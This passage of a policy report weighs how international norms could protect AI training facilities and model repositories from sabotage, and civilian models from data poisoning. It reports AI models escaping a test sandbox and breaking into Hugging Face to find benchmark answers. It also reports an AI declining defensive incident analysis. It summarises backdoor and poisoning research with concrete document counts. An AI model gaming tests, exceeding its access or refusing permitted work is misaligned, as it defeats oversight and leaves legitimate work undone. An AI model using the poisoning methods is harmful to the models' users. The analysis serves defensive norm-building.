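The gap is narrower in practice than the norm's wording suggests, because an attacker who disables the shared cooling plant to stop the training run also cuts off the hospitals, which the norm would cover. The norm would still not cover an attack that corrupts only the software coordinating the training chips. A lab could try to close the gap by running a small hospital service in every training hall, but this would be hard to distinguish from using patients as a shield.

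It is also difficult to know in advance which services rely on which facilities. In October 2025, a configuration error at Amazon's cloud business disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies for less than a day. Montgomery cited it as a mild version of what a saboteur could do. The list of dependent services is also growing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as becoming essential to managing the electric grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. An attacker who believed a data hall ran only a chatbot might find that it also helped balance a region's power supply. A norm that protects facilities because of the public services they support would have to make the attacker responsible for finding out what those services are.

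### Thresholds of size and capability

A size threshold would cover the training hall, whether or not the public uses anything in it. Electrical power is the simplest measure. An American executive order of July 2025 offers faster permits to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, and the American Security Project recommends that threshold for a new critical infrastructure sector. A bill by two members of Congress would apply environmental reporting rules above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The unit matters as much as the number, because a 100-megawatt threshold would cover the whole campus if applied per site but only the training hall if applied per hall.

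Computing capacity is a more direct measure, but a threshold based on it becomes outdated faster. A 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report AI training clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in a number format commonly used for training, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. The next generation of chips was more than twice as fast, so fewer than 50,000 would be enough. A fixed threshold therefore covers more sites every year. Computing capacity is also harder for outsiders to check than power, which they can estimate from cooling equipment and electrical connections.

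The June 2026 executive order uses a threshold based on what a model can do. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. This threshold may suit the order's purpose of giving the government early access to such models, but it would be a poor basis for a norm. Other governments cannot apply a secret test, and the norm would give special protection to the models that are best at hacking, the ones a rival has most reason to fear.

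Any high threshold favors the countries with the largest facilities. A 100-megawatt rule would not protect a five-megawatt data center that runs AI services for every public hospital in a small country. Excluding such facilities would make consensus at the UN harder to reach, since most members have no frontier lab to protect.

### Combining the definitions

The table shows how each definition applies to the campus.

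| Definition | Training hall | Hospital hall | Rented hall | Weights at head office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National designation | Host state decides | Host state decides | Host state decides | Home state decides |
| List of sites | Covered if listed | Covered if listed | Covered if listed | Covered only if the office is listed |
| Public services | Not covered before release | Covered | Bank covered, studio not | Not covered |
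| 100 megawatts of AI load per site | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Not covered |

No single definition covers both the training run and the small hospital data center without relying on a government to designate or list them. A drafter can cover both by using a numerical threshold for training and a public-service test for everything else. The threshold belongs in an annex, which states could revise as chips improve. Governments could then use designation and lists to notify other governments, and a site would not lose protection because its own government chose not to disclose it.

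Model weights need separate wording because they are not tied to a building. The systems that keep a campus running also need separate wording. According to ARI, losing even 0.1 percent of the data packets that pass between chips can stall a training run, so a saboteur may not need to enter the data hall. Existing guidance names energy and water as critical, but it might not cover a private cooling plant or fiber link. Openly shared models and sites with military customers raise further problems that a definition alone cannot solve.

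A clause along these lines might read (the wording is again the author's illustration):

> This text applies to facilities that train general-purpose AI models at the scale set out in the annex, and to facilities of any size that run AI services on which the public relies. It also covers the power, cooling and network systems that serve these facilities, and the weights of models trained at that scale, wherever the developer or its contractors hold them. States may notify one another of such facilities in confidence. An attack on a facility is not permitted merely because the facility is missing from a list.

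## Extending the protection of the internet's public core to shared AI models

The clause above protects model weights wherever the developer or its contractors hold them. It does not protect downloaded copies of an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use. Those copies run in many countries, on computers the developer knows nothing about. If a government designated such a model as critical infrastructure, the designation would cover only the copies on its own territory.

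The internet's public core consists of the shared technical systems, such as routing, naming and cables, on which the whole network depends. Many states support a norm against damaging it, but no state or international commission is publicly known to have formally proposed extending that norm to AI models. *If open source is to win, it must go public*, by Tan, Vincent and colleagues, comes fairly close by describing AI models as potential public goods. However, it proposes public infrastructure that makes models accessible, rather than restraint by hostile governments.

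### Origin and wording of the public-core norm

The norm of protecting the internet's public core began with a policy brief for a Dutch government advisory council. In *The public core of the internet*, Broeders (2015) argued that the internet's main protocols are a global public good and that governments were damaging them for national ends. Some built backdoors into technical standards, and others blocked content through the naming system, which translates web addresses into numbers. Broeders wanted states to treat the core as a "neutral zone". He called this an "extended national interest", because every state needs a trustworthy internet for its own purposes.

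The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent group with members from the United States, China, Russia and more than a dozen other countries, took up the idea in its *Call to Protect the Public Core of the Internet* (2017). The commission called on states and private groups to neither carry out nor knowingly allow activity that "intentionally and substantially damages" the core's general availability or integrity.

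The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace asked experts to score types of infrastructure from zero to ten to help it decide what the public core includes. According to *Global Commission Proposes Definition of the Public Core of the Internet*, every category scored between 6.02 and 9.01, so there was no obvious cutoff. The commission chose four elements: routing, naming and numbering, the cryptographic systems that establish identity, and physical transmission media such as cables. A longer definition from the commission adds widely used software and data centers, and allows for further additions. But the commission returned to the original four elements in its *Statement on the Interpretation of the Norm on Non-Interference* (2021).

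The words "intentionally and substantially" leave room for spying. Broeders explained in *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core* (2021) that many states let their armed forces and intelligence agencies operate through the core's protocols and cables, even if they would not approve of serious damage across borders. The commission defined harm to "general availability" as a substantial impact on the general population. Under that definition, a government would probably violate the norm by disabling the naming system for a whole region, but not by diverting one suspect's traffic.

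### Uptake by the European Union and the United Nations

The Paris Call, a French declaration of November 2018, repeated the commission's wording almost exactly. By 2021, 78 states had signed it, including every EU member. The EU put the idea into law in its 2019 Cybersecurity Act. According to the EastWest Institute's *European Union Embeds Protection of the Public Core of the Internet* (2019), the act describes the core as a global public good and tasks the EU's cybersecurity agency with helping members protect it. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), which would repeal and replace the 2019 act.

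States at the UN were less receptive. In 2020 the Netherlands asked states to protect the core through guidance on the existing critical-infrastructure norm, and 18 of 49 written comments on an early draft referred to the core directly or indirectly. China objected to introducing concepts that lacked global consensus. Britain fully supported protecting the internet's general availability but had doubts about the phrase "public core". The United States, Japan and Estonia questioned a related proposal on infrastructure that crosses borders.

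In its final 2021 report, the open working group described threats to "the general availability or integrity of the Internet" as a growing concern and asked states to "endeavor to ensure" both, but it did not use the phrase "public core". The commission considered this an endorsement of its norm's main principles. That reading is generous, because a request to look after the internet is weaker than a promise not to attack it. The Internet Governance Forum's *Non-interference with the Public Core of the Internet* (2021), a report on a panel of officials and specialists, presents the UN wording as an enhanced interpretation of the infrastructure norm. The panel also asked for clearer definitions of "public" and of what would violate the norm.

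### Three reasons for restraint

The norm's advocates appealed mainly to self-interest, though nobody can prove why a particular government supported it. They argued that everyone depends on the core, including the operators of other infrastructure. It also has no real substitute, because a country that adopted its own naming system could no longer be sure of reaching everyone else. And damage to the core tends to spread. Pakistan's 2008 block on YouTube had worldwide effects. In 2016 an attack on Dyn, an American provider of naming services, severely disrupted traffic in the United States and affected parts of Europe.

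These reasons have not stopped state hackers. The commission found that, in the vast majority of past cases to which its norm might apply, investigators had linked the interference to states or their affiliates. Still, Broeders wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet attacked the core's routing and naming systems to the fullest extent possible. A shared interest may discourage the worst attacks without preventing smaller ones, and an AI version of the norm could probably not achieve much more.

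### Which AI assets pass the same tests

The most popular open-weight models easily pass the test of dependence. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had received more than 3 billion downloads in six months and that developers had built more than 300,000 other models from them. These are the company's own figures, and automated systems inflate download counts, but independent figures also show heavy use across borders. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, reports in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) that Chinese models account for 41 percent of a year's downloads from the site.

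Open-weight models meet the other tests less well. Interest in a new model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face, and developers can often switch to another. If the company that made a model is attacked, everyone else's copies still work. The greater danger is to integrity. If someone hid a flaw in a popular model before its release, the flaw could pass into thousands of models built from it, including some used by the attacker's own companies. The commission dealt with tampering during development in a separate norm.

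Repositories, the sites where developers publish and download models, datasets and code, fit the analogy better. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the largest one for AI. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al.) describes it as the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. It had 13 million users and more than two million public models by the end of 2025, and over 30 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts. The files are easy to copy, but a replacement site would need to persuade users that its copies were genuine, and software that fetches models automatically would still look for them at the old address. An attacker who corrupted popular files could not easily keep them from reaching users in its own country.

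The commission's longer definition already includes the source code and update systems of software that large portions of the internet-using public rely on, as well as the data centers that house content. A repository of AI models resembles both, although the definition does not mention such repositories.

Many organizations also depend on the major clouds, but an attack often damages service in only one region. After Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on March 1, 2026, banks, payment firms and a taxi and delivery platform reported disruption. *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) calls for an international legal framework to protect data centers and seabed cables. Customers can move to another cloud, though seldom quickly. Whether the attacker is also harmed depends on who was using the damaged data centers.

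Closed frontier models, whose weights the developer keeps private, have the weakest claim to this protection. They may have millions of users, but a rival government can shut one down without breaking anything its own citizens use, especially if the developer doesn't offer the model in that country. Such a model may still deserve protection because hospitals or banks depend on it, but the critical-infrastructure norm is a better basis for protecting it.

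| Asset | Used across many countries | Hard to replace | Damage likely to reach the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular open-weight model | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if the attacker plants a hidden flaw before release |
| Main model repository | Yes | Yes, at least at first | Yes, if popular files are corrupted |
| Major cloud | Yes | Yes, in the short term | Depends on the customers in the region |
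| Closed frontier model | Often | Depends on the task | Seldom, if the attacker's country does not use it |

### A shared repository or a national champion

In 2025 South Korea named five national champions, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to produce competitive domestic models. Hugging Face's figures show that models typically get the most use in the region where they were developed. Sabotaging a Korean champion would therefore mainly harm South Korea, so an attacker would have little selfish reason to hold back. If the norm covered such companies anyway, any government could describe an AI company it favored as a global public good.

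Companies from rival countries publish AI models on the same repositories. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 but more than 100 models and other releases in 2025. Google and Meta publish there too. An American or Chinese intelligence service that wrecked the site would damage a route by which its own country's companies reach users abroad. Both governments therefore have a reason to protect the repository, even if they agree on little else about AI.

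Qwen is a harder case because it belongs to Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, but developers all over the world build on it. The norm can address this by protecting published files rather than their publisher. It would then prohibit replacing a Qwen release on a public repository with a corrupted copy, but not attacking Alibaba's next training run, which the rules for training facilities could forbid.

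### What the July 2026 intrusion showed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, when the models escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers. The intrusion lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI reportedly learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16.

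The attack began when Hugging Face's systems processed a malicious dataset. It ran code that gave the AI agents access to one machine, and from there they collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. An open repository has to process files from strangers, so this risk is hard to eliminate. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company verified that its published software was clean.

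The incident is therefore good evidence that intruders can get deep inside the main repository. But it is weak evidence of how much the world depends on the repository, because users never had to manage without it for weeks or work out which of their downloaded models were corrupt. A state with the same access might have tried to alter popular files, and nobody knows how quickly users would have noticed.

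The intrusion also shows how much a norm with the commission's threshold of intentional and substantial damage would leave out. No state is known to have been involved, and the agents were not trying to cause damage. A Hugging Face employee found that they had made every potentially destructive request to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. The norm would not cover an intrusion like this even if a government's own agents had carried it out.

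### Objections and replies

One objection is that AI models are replaceable, and Hugging Face's response to the intrusion supports it. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it involved real attack code. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. If a company can change models during an emergency, few individual models deserve the same status as the internet's naming system. The objection doesn't apply to repositories, because developers need a trustworthy place to get the replacement.

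The commission's public core includes systems with no central point of control, such as internet routing, and systems with many parts, such as undersea cables. Protection therefore doesn't depend on having an equivalent of the naming system's root, the single master directory that everyone must share. Critics could still object that AI has no such root, which is true. CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* makes this point, and one commenter, Mark Datysgeld, correctly adds that anyone can copy a model's weights, retrain them and run them independently. He also mentions distribution platforms as a possible chokepoint, though he doubts that any will become unavoidable.

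A few companies would gain from special protection. The 200 most popular models on Hugging Face account for 49.6 percent of downloads, and Hugging Face itself would benefit most. The norm can reduce this advantage by describing what a repository does instead of naming one, so that a competitor or a public archive would qualify on the same terms. In return for protection, states could expect companies to follow the commission's separate norm that makers of essential digital products should put security first and be open about how they handle flaws.

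Some governments may block foreign models or build their own to avoid relying on them. They would have less to lose from an attack on a shared repository, which weakens the appeal to self-interest. They could still accept the norm, because a state can promise not to damage a repository without allowing its models into the country. Similarly, under the internet norm, a government can restrict traffic at home and still agree not to damage the network for everyone else.

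The opposite danger is that governments would use the norm to claim control. In a 2021 paper for the UN's telecommunications agency, Russia borrowed the term "public core" and argued that states must guarantee its stability. The commission objected that its norm was meant to restrain states and gave them no authority over the internet. A government could misuse an AI version in the same way, perhaps to decide which models a repository may host, so the text should rule out that reading.

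On balance, the extension is worth proposing for repositories and the files they publish, while clouds and closed models fit better under the critical-infrastructure norm. The commission's threshold needs one change. Most people who download models are developers, so an attack on a repository might not affect the general population until the products built on those models failed. The text should therefore count harm to those products. It would also do well to avoid the phrase "public core", since Britain accepted the substance at the UN but not the name. A clause might read (the wording is the author's illustration, adapted from the commission's norm):

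> States should not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that intentionally and substantially damage the availability or integrity of repositories from which users in many countries obtain AI models, datasets or related software. Damage includes harm to services that rely on the published files. This commitment applies regardless of who owns the repository. It does not give states authority over what a repository publishes or oblige them to admit foreign models.

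## Wording a ban on sabotage

The repository clause above forbids only intentional and substantial damage. Large training facilities need stricter wording, because a saboteur can set a project back by weeks without breaking any machines. The drafter has to decide which acts to forbid, what the attacker must have intended, how much harm counts, and whether a failed attack or preparation for a later one is a breach.

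### The forbidden act and the attacker's intent

An intruder could delete a lab's code and saved weights, slow a training run, make chips fail early, or interrupt cooling or power. A list of such methods would soon be outdated, so the ban should describe their results instead. "Destroy" and "disable" cover the visible cases. "Degrade" matters more, because it covers a cluster that still runs but does less or worse work than it should. The existing infrastructure norm may not cover that kind of harm to a model in training. Poisoning a model mainly harms its users, so it needs its own clause.

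Without limits, "degrade" would cover too much. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a model of competition between states, lists chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers as resources that a rival could try to degrade, by means that include diplomacy and economic coercion as well as hacking. A government that refuses to sell chips to a rival also slows the rival's AI projects, and the United States would not accept a norm that banned its export controls. The clause should therefore cover cyber operations and tampering with equipment before delivery, and exclude trade policy.

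Whether the ban should depend on intent is harder to settle. If only deliberate harm counts, an attacker who wrecks a cluster can claim it was a spying operation that went wrong. But under a ban on all harm, a spy who accidentally restarts one server would be in breach, and governments that spy will refuse to endorse it. One solution is to treat any deliberate degradation as a breach, however small the loss, and to count accidental harm only if it was substantial and the attacker could have foreseen it.

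### Stuxnet and fast16

Stuxnet is the best-documented precedent for covert sabotage of a strategic program. The malware attacked the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), a technical analysis, describes two versions. The first raised the pressure inside the centrifuges while showing the plant's operators a recording of normal readings. The second changed the speed of the rotors about once a month. Langner concluded that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but tried to wear them out instead, because Iranian engineers would have found the cause of a sudden mass failure.

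The centrifuges' poor reliability helped hide the attack. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) used international inspectors' reports to show that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. But officials close to the inspectors said that up to 10 percent could fail in a normal year, and the plant's output rose during the same months. Although security researchers had already analyzed the malware, Albright and colleagues called it only a "reasonable explanation" for the damage and considered badly made parts as an alternative.

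Later accounts are more definite about the losses. *After Stuxnet* (Van Dine, 2017) puts them at roughly 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges. Iran also shut down groups of machines for months, which protected them from the malware but stopped them from enriching uranium. A lab that suspects an intruder could also have to decide whether to shut down its machines, and it might lose more time to the search than to the sabotage.

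The older malware fast16 more closely resembles an attack on AI training. It dates from 2005 and introduced small, systematic errors into scientific calculations without harming the computers, according to SentinelOne's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes it as almost certainly state-sponsored, probably American, and deployed against Iran. Symantec's follow-up analysis, *Fast16*, established that it targeted simulations of nuclear detonations.

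Scientists can usually catch such errors by repeating a calculation on another computer. But fast16 spread through the local network, so a second computer there would probably have given the same wrong answer. A copy sat in a public malware database for nearly a decade, and almost no antivirus program flagged it. Nobody outside the program knows how much harm it did. Symantec found hints that the users had noticed something odd and gone back to an older version of their software, which the attackers then targeted too.

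### Why degraded training is hard to prove

Errors in a training run would be even harder to recognize than errors in a simulation, because physics determines a simulation's right answer, but nobody knows in advance exactly how good a new model should be. Labs forecast a run's progress from smaller runs, so a large shortfall would stand out, but a small one could pass for a poor choice of data or settings. Large runs also stop when chips fail or network links break, so a saboteur who caused slightly more of these failures could stay hidden, as the attackers at Natanz did for years.

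Even a company that has found its saboteur may struggle to establish the damage. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, fired an intern for allegedly interfering with AI training. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, relayed social media claims that the intern had planted malicious code, caused up to $10 million in damage and sat through meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance called reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated" and denied any effect on its large models. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). A lab attacked from abroad might have the machines and records, as ByteDance did, but no suspect.

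A lab could test its suspicions by repeating part of the run from saved weights on other machines. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, but the lab could afford to repeat a short stretch. Those machines would have to be on a separate network because of how fast16 spread. Even without sabotage, two runs seldom match exactly, so the lab would have to look for a consistent difference. Even if it found one, it would not know who was responsible. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that attacks on cooling and power controls also leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike does.

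Malicious code is usually better evidence of sabotage than lost output. The second version of Stuxnet still contained the dormant attack routines of the first, which Langner considers by far the best evidence of the attackers' aim. If the clause covered only operations that caused a measurable loss, a lab could find such code in its cluster and still be unable to show a breach. The clause should therefore forbid operations "intended to" degrade a facility, even if they fail or the lab's defenses stop them.

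### Whether a 10 percent slowdown is substantial

The ban still needs a threshold for accidental harm, and the choice of threshold matters a lot, as an example shows. Suppose a four-month training run costs $200 million, and an intruder's software causes the chips to complete 10 percent less work each day. That cost is close to the estimate RAND cited for Google's Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model. Newer models may well cost more, and IAPS puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars, including data and labor.

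The run then takes 1.11 times as long (1 ÷ 0.9), so 120 days become about 133. If costs rise in proportion to time, the lab spends about $22 million more. If the slowdown begins after three months, it affects only the last 30 days, which become about 33, at an extra cost of roughly $5.6 million.

Neither the UN infrastructure norm nor the commission's norm on the public core sets a numerical threshold for damage. The table applies some possible tests, using illustrative cutoffs.

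| Test of substantial damage | Slowdown throughout the run | Slowdown in the last month |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Not met | Not met |
| Loss of a public service | Not met | Not met |
| Extra cost above $10 million | Met | Not met |
| Delay of at least a week | Met | Not met |

A delay test is better than a cost test, because the cost of training changes quickly and a lab may care more about its lead than its budget. A percentage test would be misleading. The slowdown takes away 10 percent of the cluster's work, close to the share of centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed at Natanz (about 11 percent), but the chips would work normally once the lab removed the intruder's software.

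Attackers could also use any published figure to work out how much damage they could do without breaching the norm. Van Dine relates that Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, thought Stuxnet seemed to have been written or governed by "a team of Washington lawyers" who wanted to limit its effects. A government with careful lawyers could plan a 12-day delay to stay under a two-week limit. This is the main reason to apply the threshold only to accidental harm, where the attacker has no planned effect to adjust. States could explain "substantial" with examples in guidance, such as a delay of a week or more, without making a number part of the norm.

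### Pre-positioning and Volt Typhoon

A state can prepare an attack years before launching it, and Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign inside American critical infrastructure, is the strongest case for a ban that covers such preparation. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory CISA issued with the NSA and FBI, attributes the campaign to China. The agencies confirmed intrusions mainly at communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, and found signs that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

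The hackers collected passwords, returned to keep them current and otherwise did little. In some cases their access could have let them interfere with server-room cooling or energy and water controls. Because the group's targets and behavior did not fit ordinary espionage, the agencies judged with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt equipment. AI data centers rely on the same kinds of cooling and power controls.

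The campaign continued after it was exposed. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, Kapko (2026) reported in October that the group had used a rapidly changing set of hijacked devices to enter hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. The group built this network of devices after an American crackdown. In *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, sources told DiMolfetta (2026) that Energy Department facilities and utilities were among those affected.

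If the clause covered only the final attack, a state could hide the means to disable every major lab and still claim to respect the norm, breaking it only in a crisis, when it mattered most. Such pre-positioning is hard to distinguish from espionage, and a government accused of it would certainly prefer to call it that. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, call Volt Typhoon an espionage campaign and classify it as data theft and hijacking, although they also record the assessment that it was preparing disruption.

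The clause can avoid part of this dispute by specifying where access is forbidden. A lab does not keep weights or research code in its cooling controls, so hidden access to those controls has little value for spying, though the readings might reveal when a large training run begins. Code designed to disrupt equipment has no use in espionage wherever an intruder plants it. A ban on such code, and on hidden access to power and cooling controls, would therefore restrict espionage relatively little. Thieves and saboteurs both need hidden access to the training network, so the clause would have to leave that access to the rules on espionage. This is a serious gap, because an intruder already in the network could turn to sabotage with almost no warning.

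### Attacks through power plants and chip suppliers

An attacker can stop a data center without entering it. In April 2021, saboteurs cut the main and backup power at Natanz, probably to break centrifuges, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. The Modern War Institute, part of the US Military Academy, points out that data centers similarly depend on local power, water and data links. Backup generators and batteries cover short interruptions, but some electrical transformers can take years to replace.

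The clause on protected facilities already covers the power, cooling and network systems that serve them. It less clearly covers a public power station that supplies a whole region, though the existing infrastructure norm protects the station anyway. Harm would be measured differently under the two norms, since an attack on the station that barely affected homes could still stop a data center. Help Net Security cites an estimate of 751 megawatts for Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

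Chip suppliers are a bigger gap. Sabotage at a chip factory would not affect a training run under way, but it could delay the next cluster by months, along with orders from customers outside AI. The factory may also be in a third country. If the clause protected every supplier, it would cover much of the electronics industry. Under a narrower purpose test, attacking a supplier would be a breach if the attacker did it to stop or degrade a protected facility, for example by altering chips so that they fail early. The attacker's purpose would often be hard to prove, but the altered chips would be good evidence.

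### A broad clause or a narrow one

The simplest broad clause would forbid any cyber operation that harms a frontier AI project. Diplomats could explain it in one sentence, and a lab would not have to argue about how much harm counts. But many cases of accidental harm from spying would become breaches, and states that already have hidden access to one another's networks would have reason to doubt that anyone intended to comply. The clause also conflicts with MAIM, the strategy of deterrence by sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes.

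A narrow clause would forbid only the destruction of data centers and long, visible outages. States could comply without changing much of what their intelligence agencies do, and outsiders could usually notice the damage or outage. But the clause would not cover sabotage that slows a training run or makes a model slightly worse. It might even encourage such sabotage, because attackers who wanted to stay within the norm would have a reason to keep the damage hidden.

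The better choice is to cover covert degradation while accepting that states will often get away with it. A lab that finds malicious code could then point to a specific broken promise, even if it cannot calculate its losses. The risk is that undetected cheating makes the whole norm look empty. Separate sentences for sabotage, pre-positioning and accidental harm would help, because a government that doubts one promise could still keep the others. A clause might read (the wording is the author's illustration):

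> States should not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations intended to destroy, disable or degrade a protected AI facility, its training runs or its stored models, whether or not the operation succeeds. Such operations include tampering with equipment before delivery and attacking a utility or supplier to stop or degrade such a facility. States should not plant disruptive code in these facilities or keep hidden access to their power or cooling controls. A state whose operation had another purpose remains responsible for substantial harm it could have foreseen.

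## Wording a ban on poisoning civilian models

The sabotage clause protects large AI facilities, but an attacker can poison a model by planting documents on public websites. The harm comes when people use the finished model, and the developer may be too small for its facilities to qualify for protection. A clause on poisoning therefore has to cover data outside the lab and can't depend on damage to a protected site.

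### How much poison an attacker needs

Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker could alter training data, and had studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption. Many image datasets were only lists of web addresses, so each developer had to download the pictures separately. When a domain on the list expired, anyone could buy it and put up different pictures. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large sets of captioned images. Earlier experiments had shown that a share that small could be enough to poison a model. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets studied were given checks that reveal altered files. Kurosaki cites the $60 figure, but developers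 have since partly fixed the weakness.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, then measured how few documents are enough to poison a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. One hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

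However, it is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only on cue, would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

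Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the web text from the first stage of training, then gave each model clean training as an agent that runs commands on a computer. With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the attacker's command for 92.7 percent of requests containing the trigger. A request counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The rate was only 13.1 percent for the smallest model, which suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

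At that rate, the poison amounted to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tested a different trigger, which worked much less often to begin with. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, that attack still worked on 1.4 percent of requests, though in a single run. The 250-document figure is therefore a poor guide to how many documents a dangerous backdoor would need, and nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier-size model.

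An attacker also has to get the documents past a lab's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds of doing this with website comments. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of about 182,000 pages, and inserted test comments into saved copies of such pages to avoid disturbing real sites. About 72 percent of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed filters for language and quality. Together, these figures give a 0.13 percent chance of placing a comment through a randomly chosen page. An attacker would therefore need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents (250 ÷ 0.0013), which automated posting could do. However, the estimate relies on one public set of filters, and the labs' own may be stricter.

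### Why poison is hard to find and remove

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, started a program on hidden backdoors. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's large language models. Nobody knows how to be certain of removing a backdoor without damaging the model. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean data slowly weakened one kind of backdoor, but the backdoors Hu and colleagues planted survived three further stages of clean training.

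The IARPA program also found "natural" backdoors, which are faulty shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these too. A lab that discovers a strange response to a phrase therefore can't assume that anyone planted the response. If the lab has kept a copy of the training data, it can get better evidence by searching for documents that contain the phrase. Identifying who wrote such a document is harder, especially if it is an anonymous web comment from two years earlier.

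Poison can also spread when developers reuse data or train one model on another's output. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, can pass it to another model through lists of numbers alone. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same for a backdoor, although the effect depended heavily on the exact setup. A developer who read every line of such data would find nothing suspicious. These experiments show that poison can spread this way, without measuring how often it does.

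### Two precedents for the wording

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace wrote a norm against tampering with products "in development and production" if doing so "may substantially impair the stability of cyberspace". The word "may" is useful because a victim can invoke the norm before the harm occurs. The commission also recognized that an attacker might insert a flaw long before using it. But the stability test fits AI badly, because a poisoned model that gives dangerous medical advice could injure many people without making cyberspace less stable.

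The commission allowed narrowly targeted operations, such as altering a few devices for military espionage. That exception would be risky for AI models. One of the triggers that Hu and colleagues used would occur naturally on a single company's computers. A state that chose such a trigger could say it had only one target, even though every copy of the model would contain the backdoor. The exception should therefore depend on how many people receive the altered model, regardless of whom the attacker meant to harm.

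*Towards a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (Maurer, Levite and Perkovich, 2017), a paper from the American think tank Carnegie, offers a second precedent. It proposes that G20 states promise not to conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally manipulates the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms", in peace or in war. States would also respond promptly when another government asked them to stop such activity on their territory. Maurer and colleagues singled out integrity because corrupted records are harder to recover from than an outage and because doubts about them can destroy confidence in the whole system.

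Much of this carries over to AI. The word "algorithms" could cover model weights, and a rule about integrity can ban poisoning without banning espionage. *Protecting Financial Data in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Maurer 2017) confirms that Carnegie deliberately left out breaches of confidentiality and brief interruptions.

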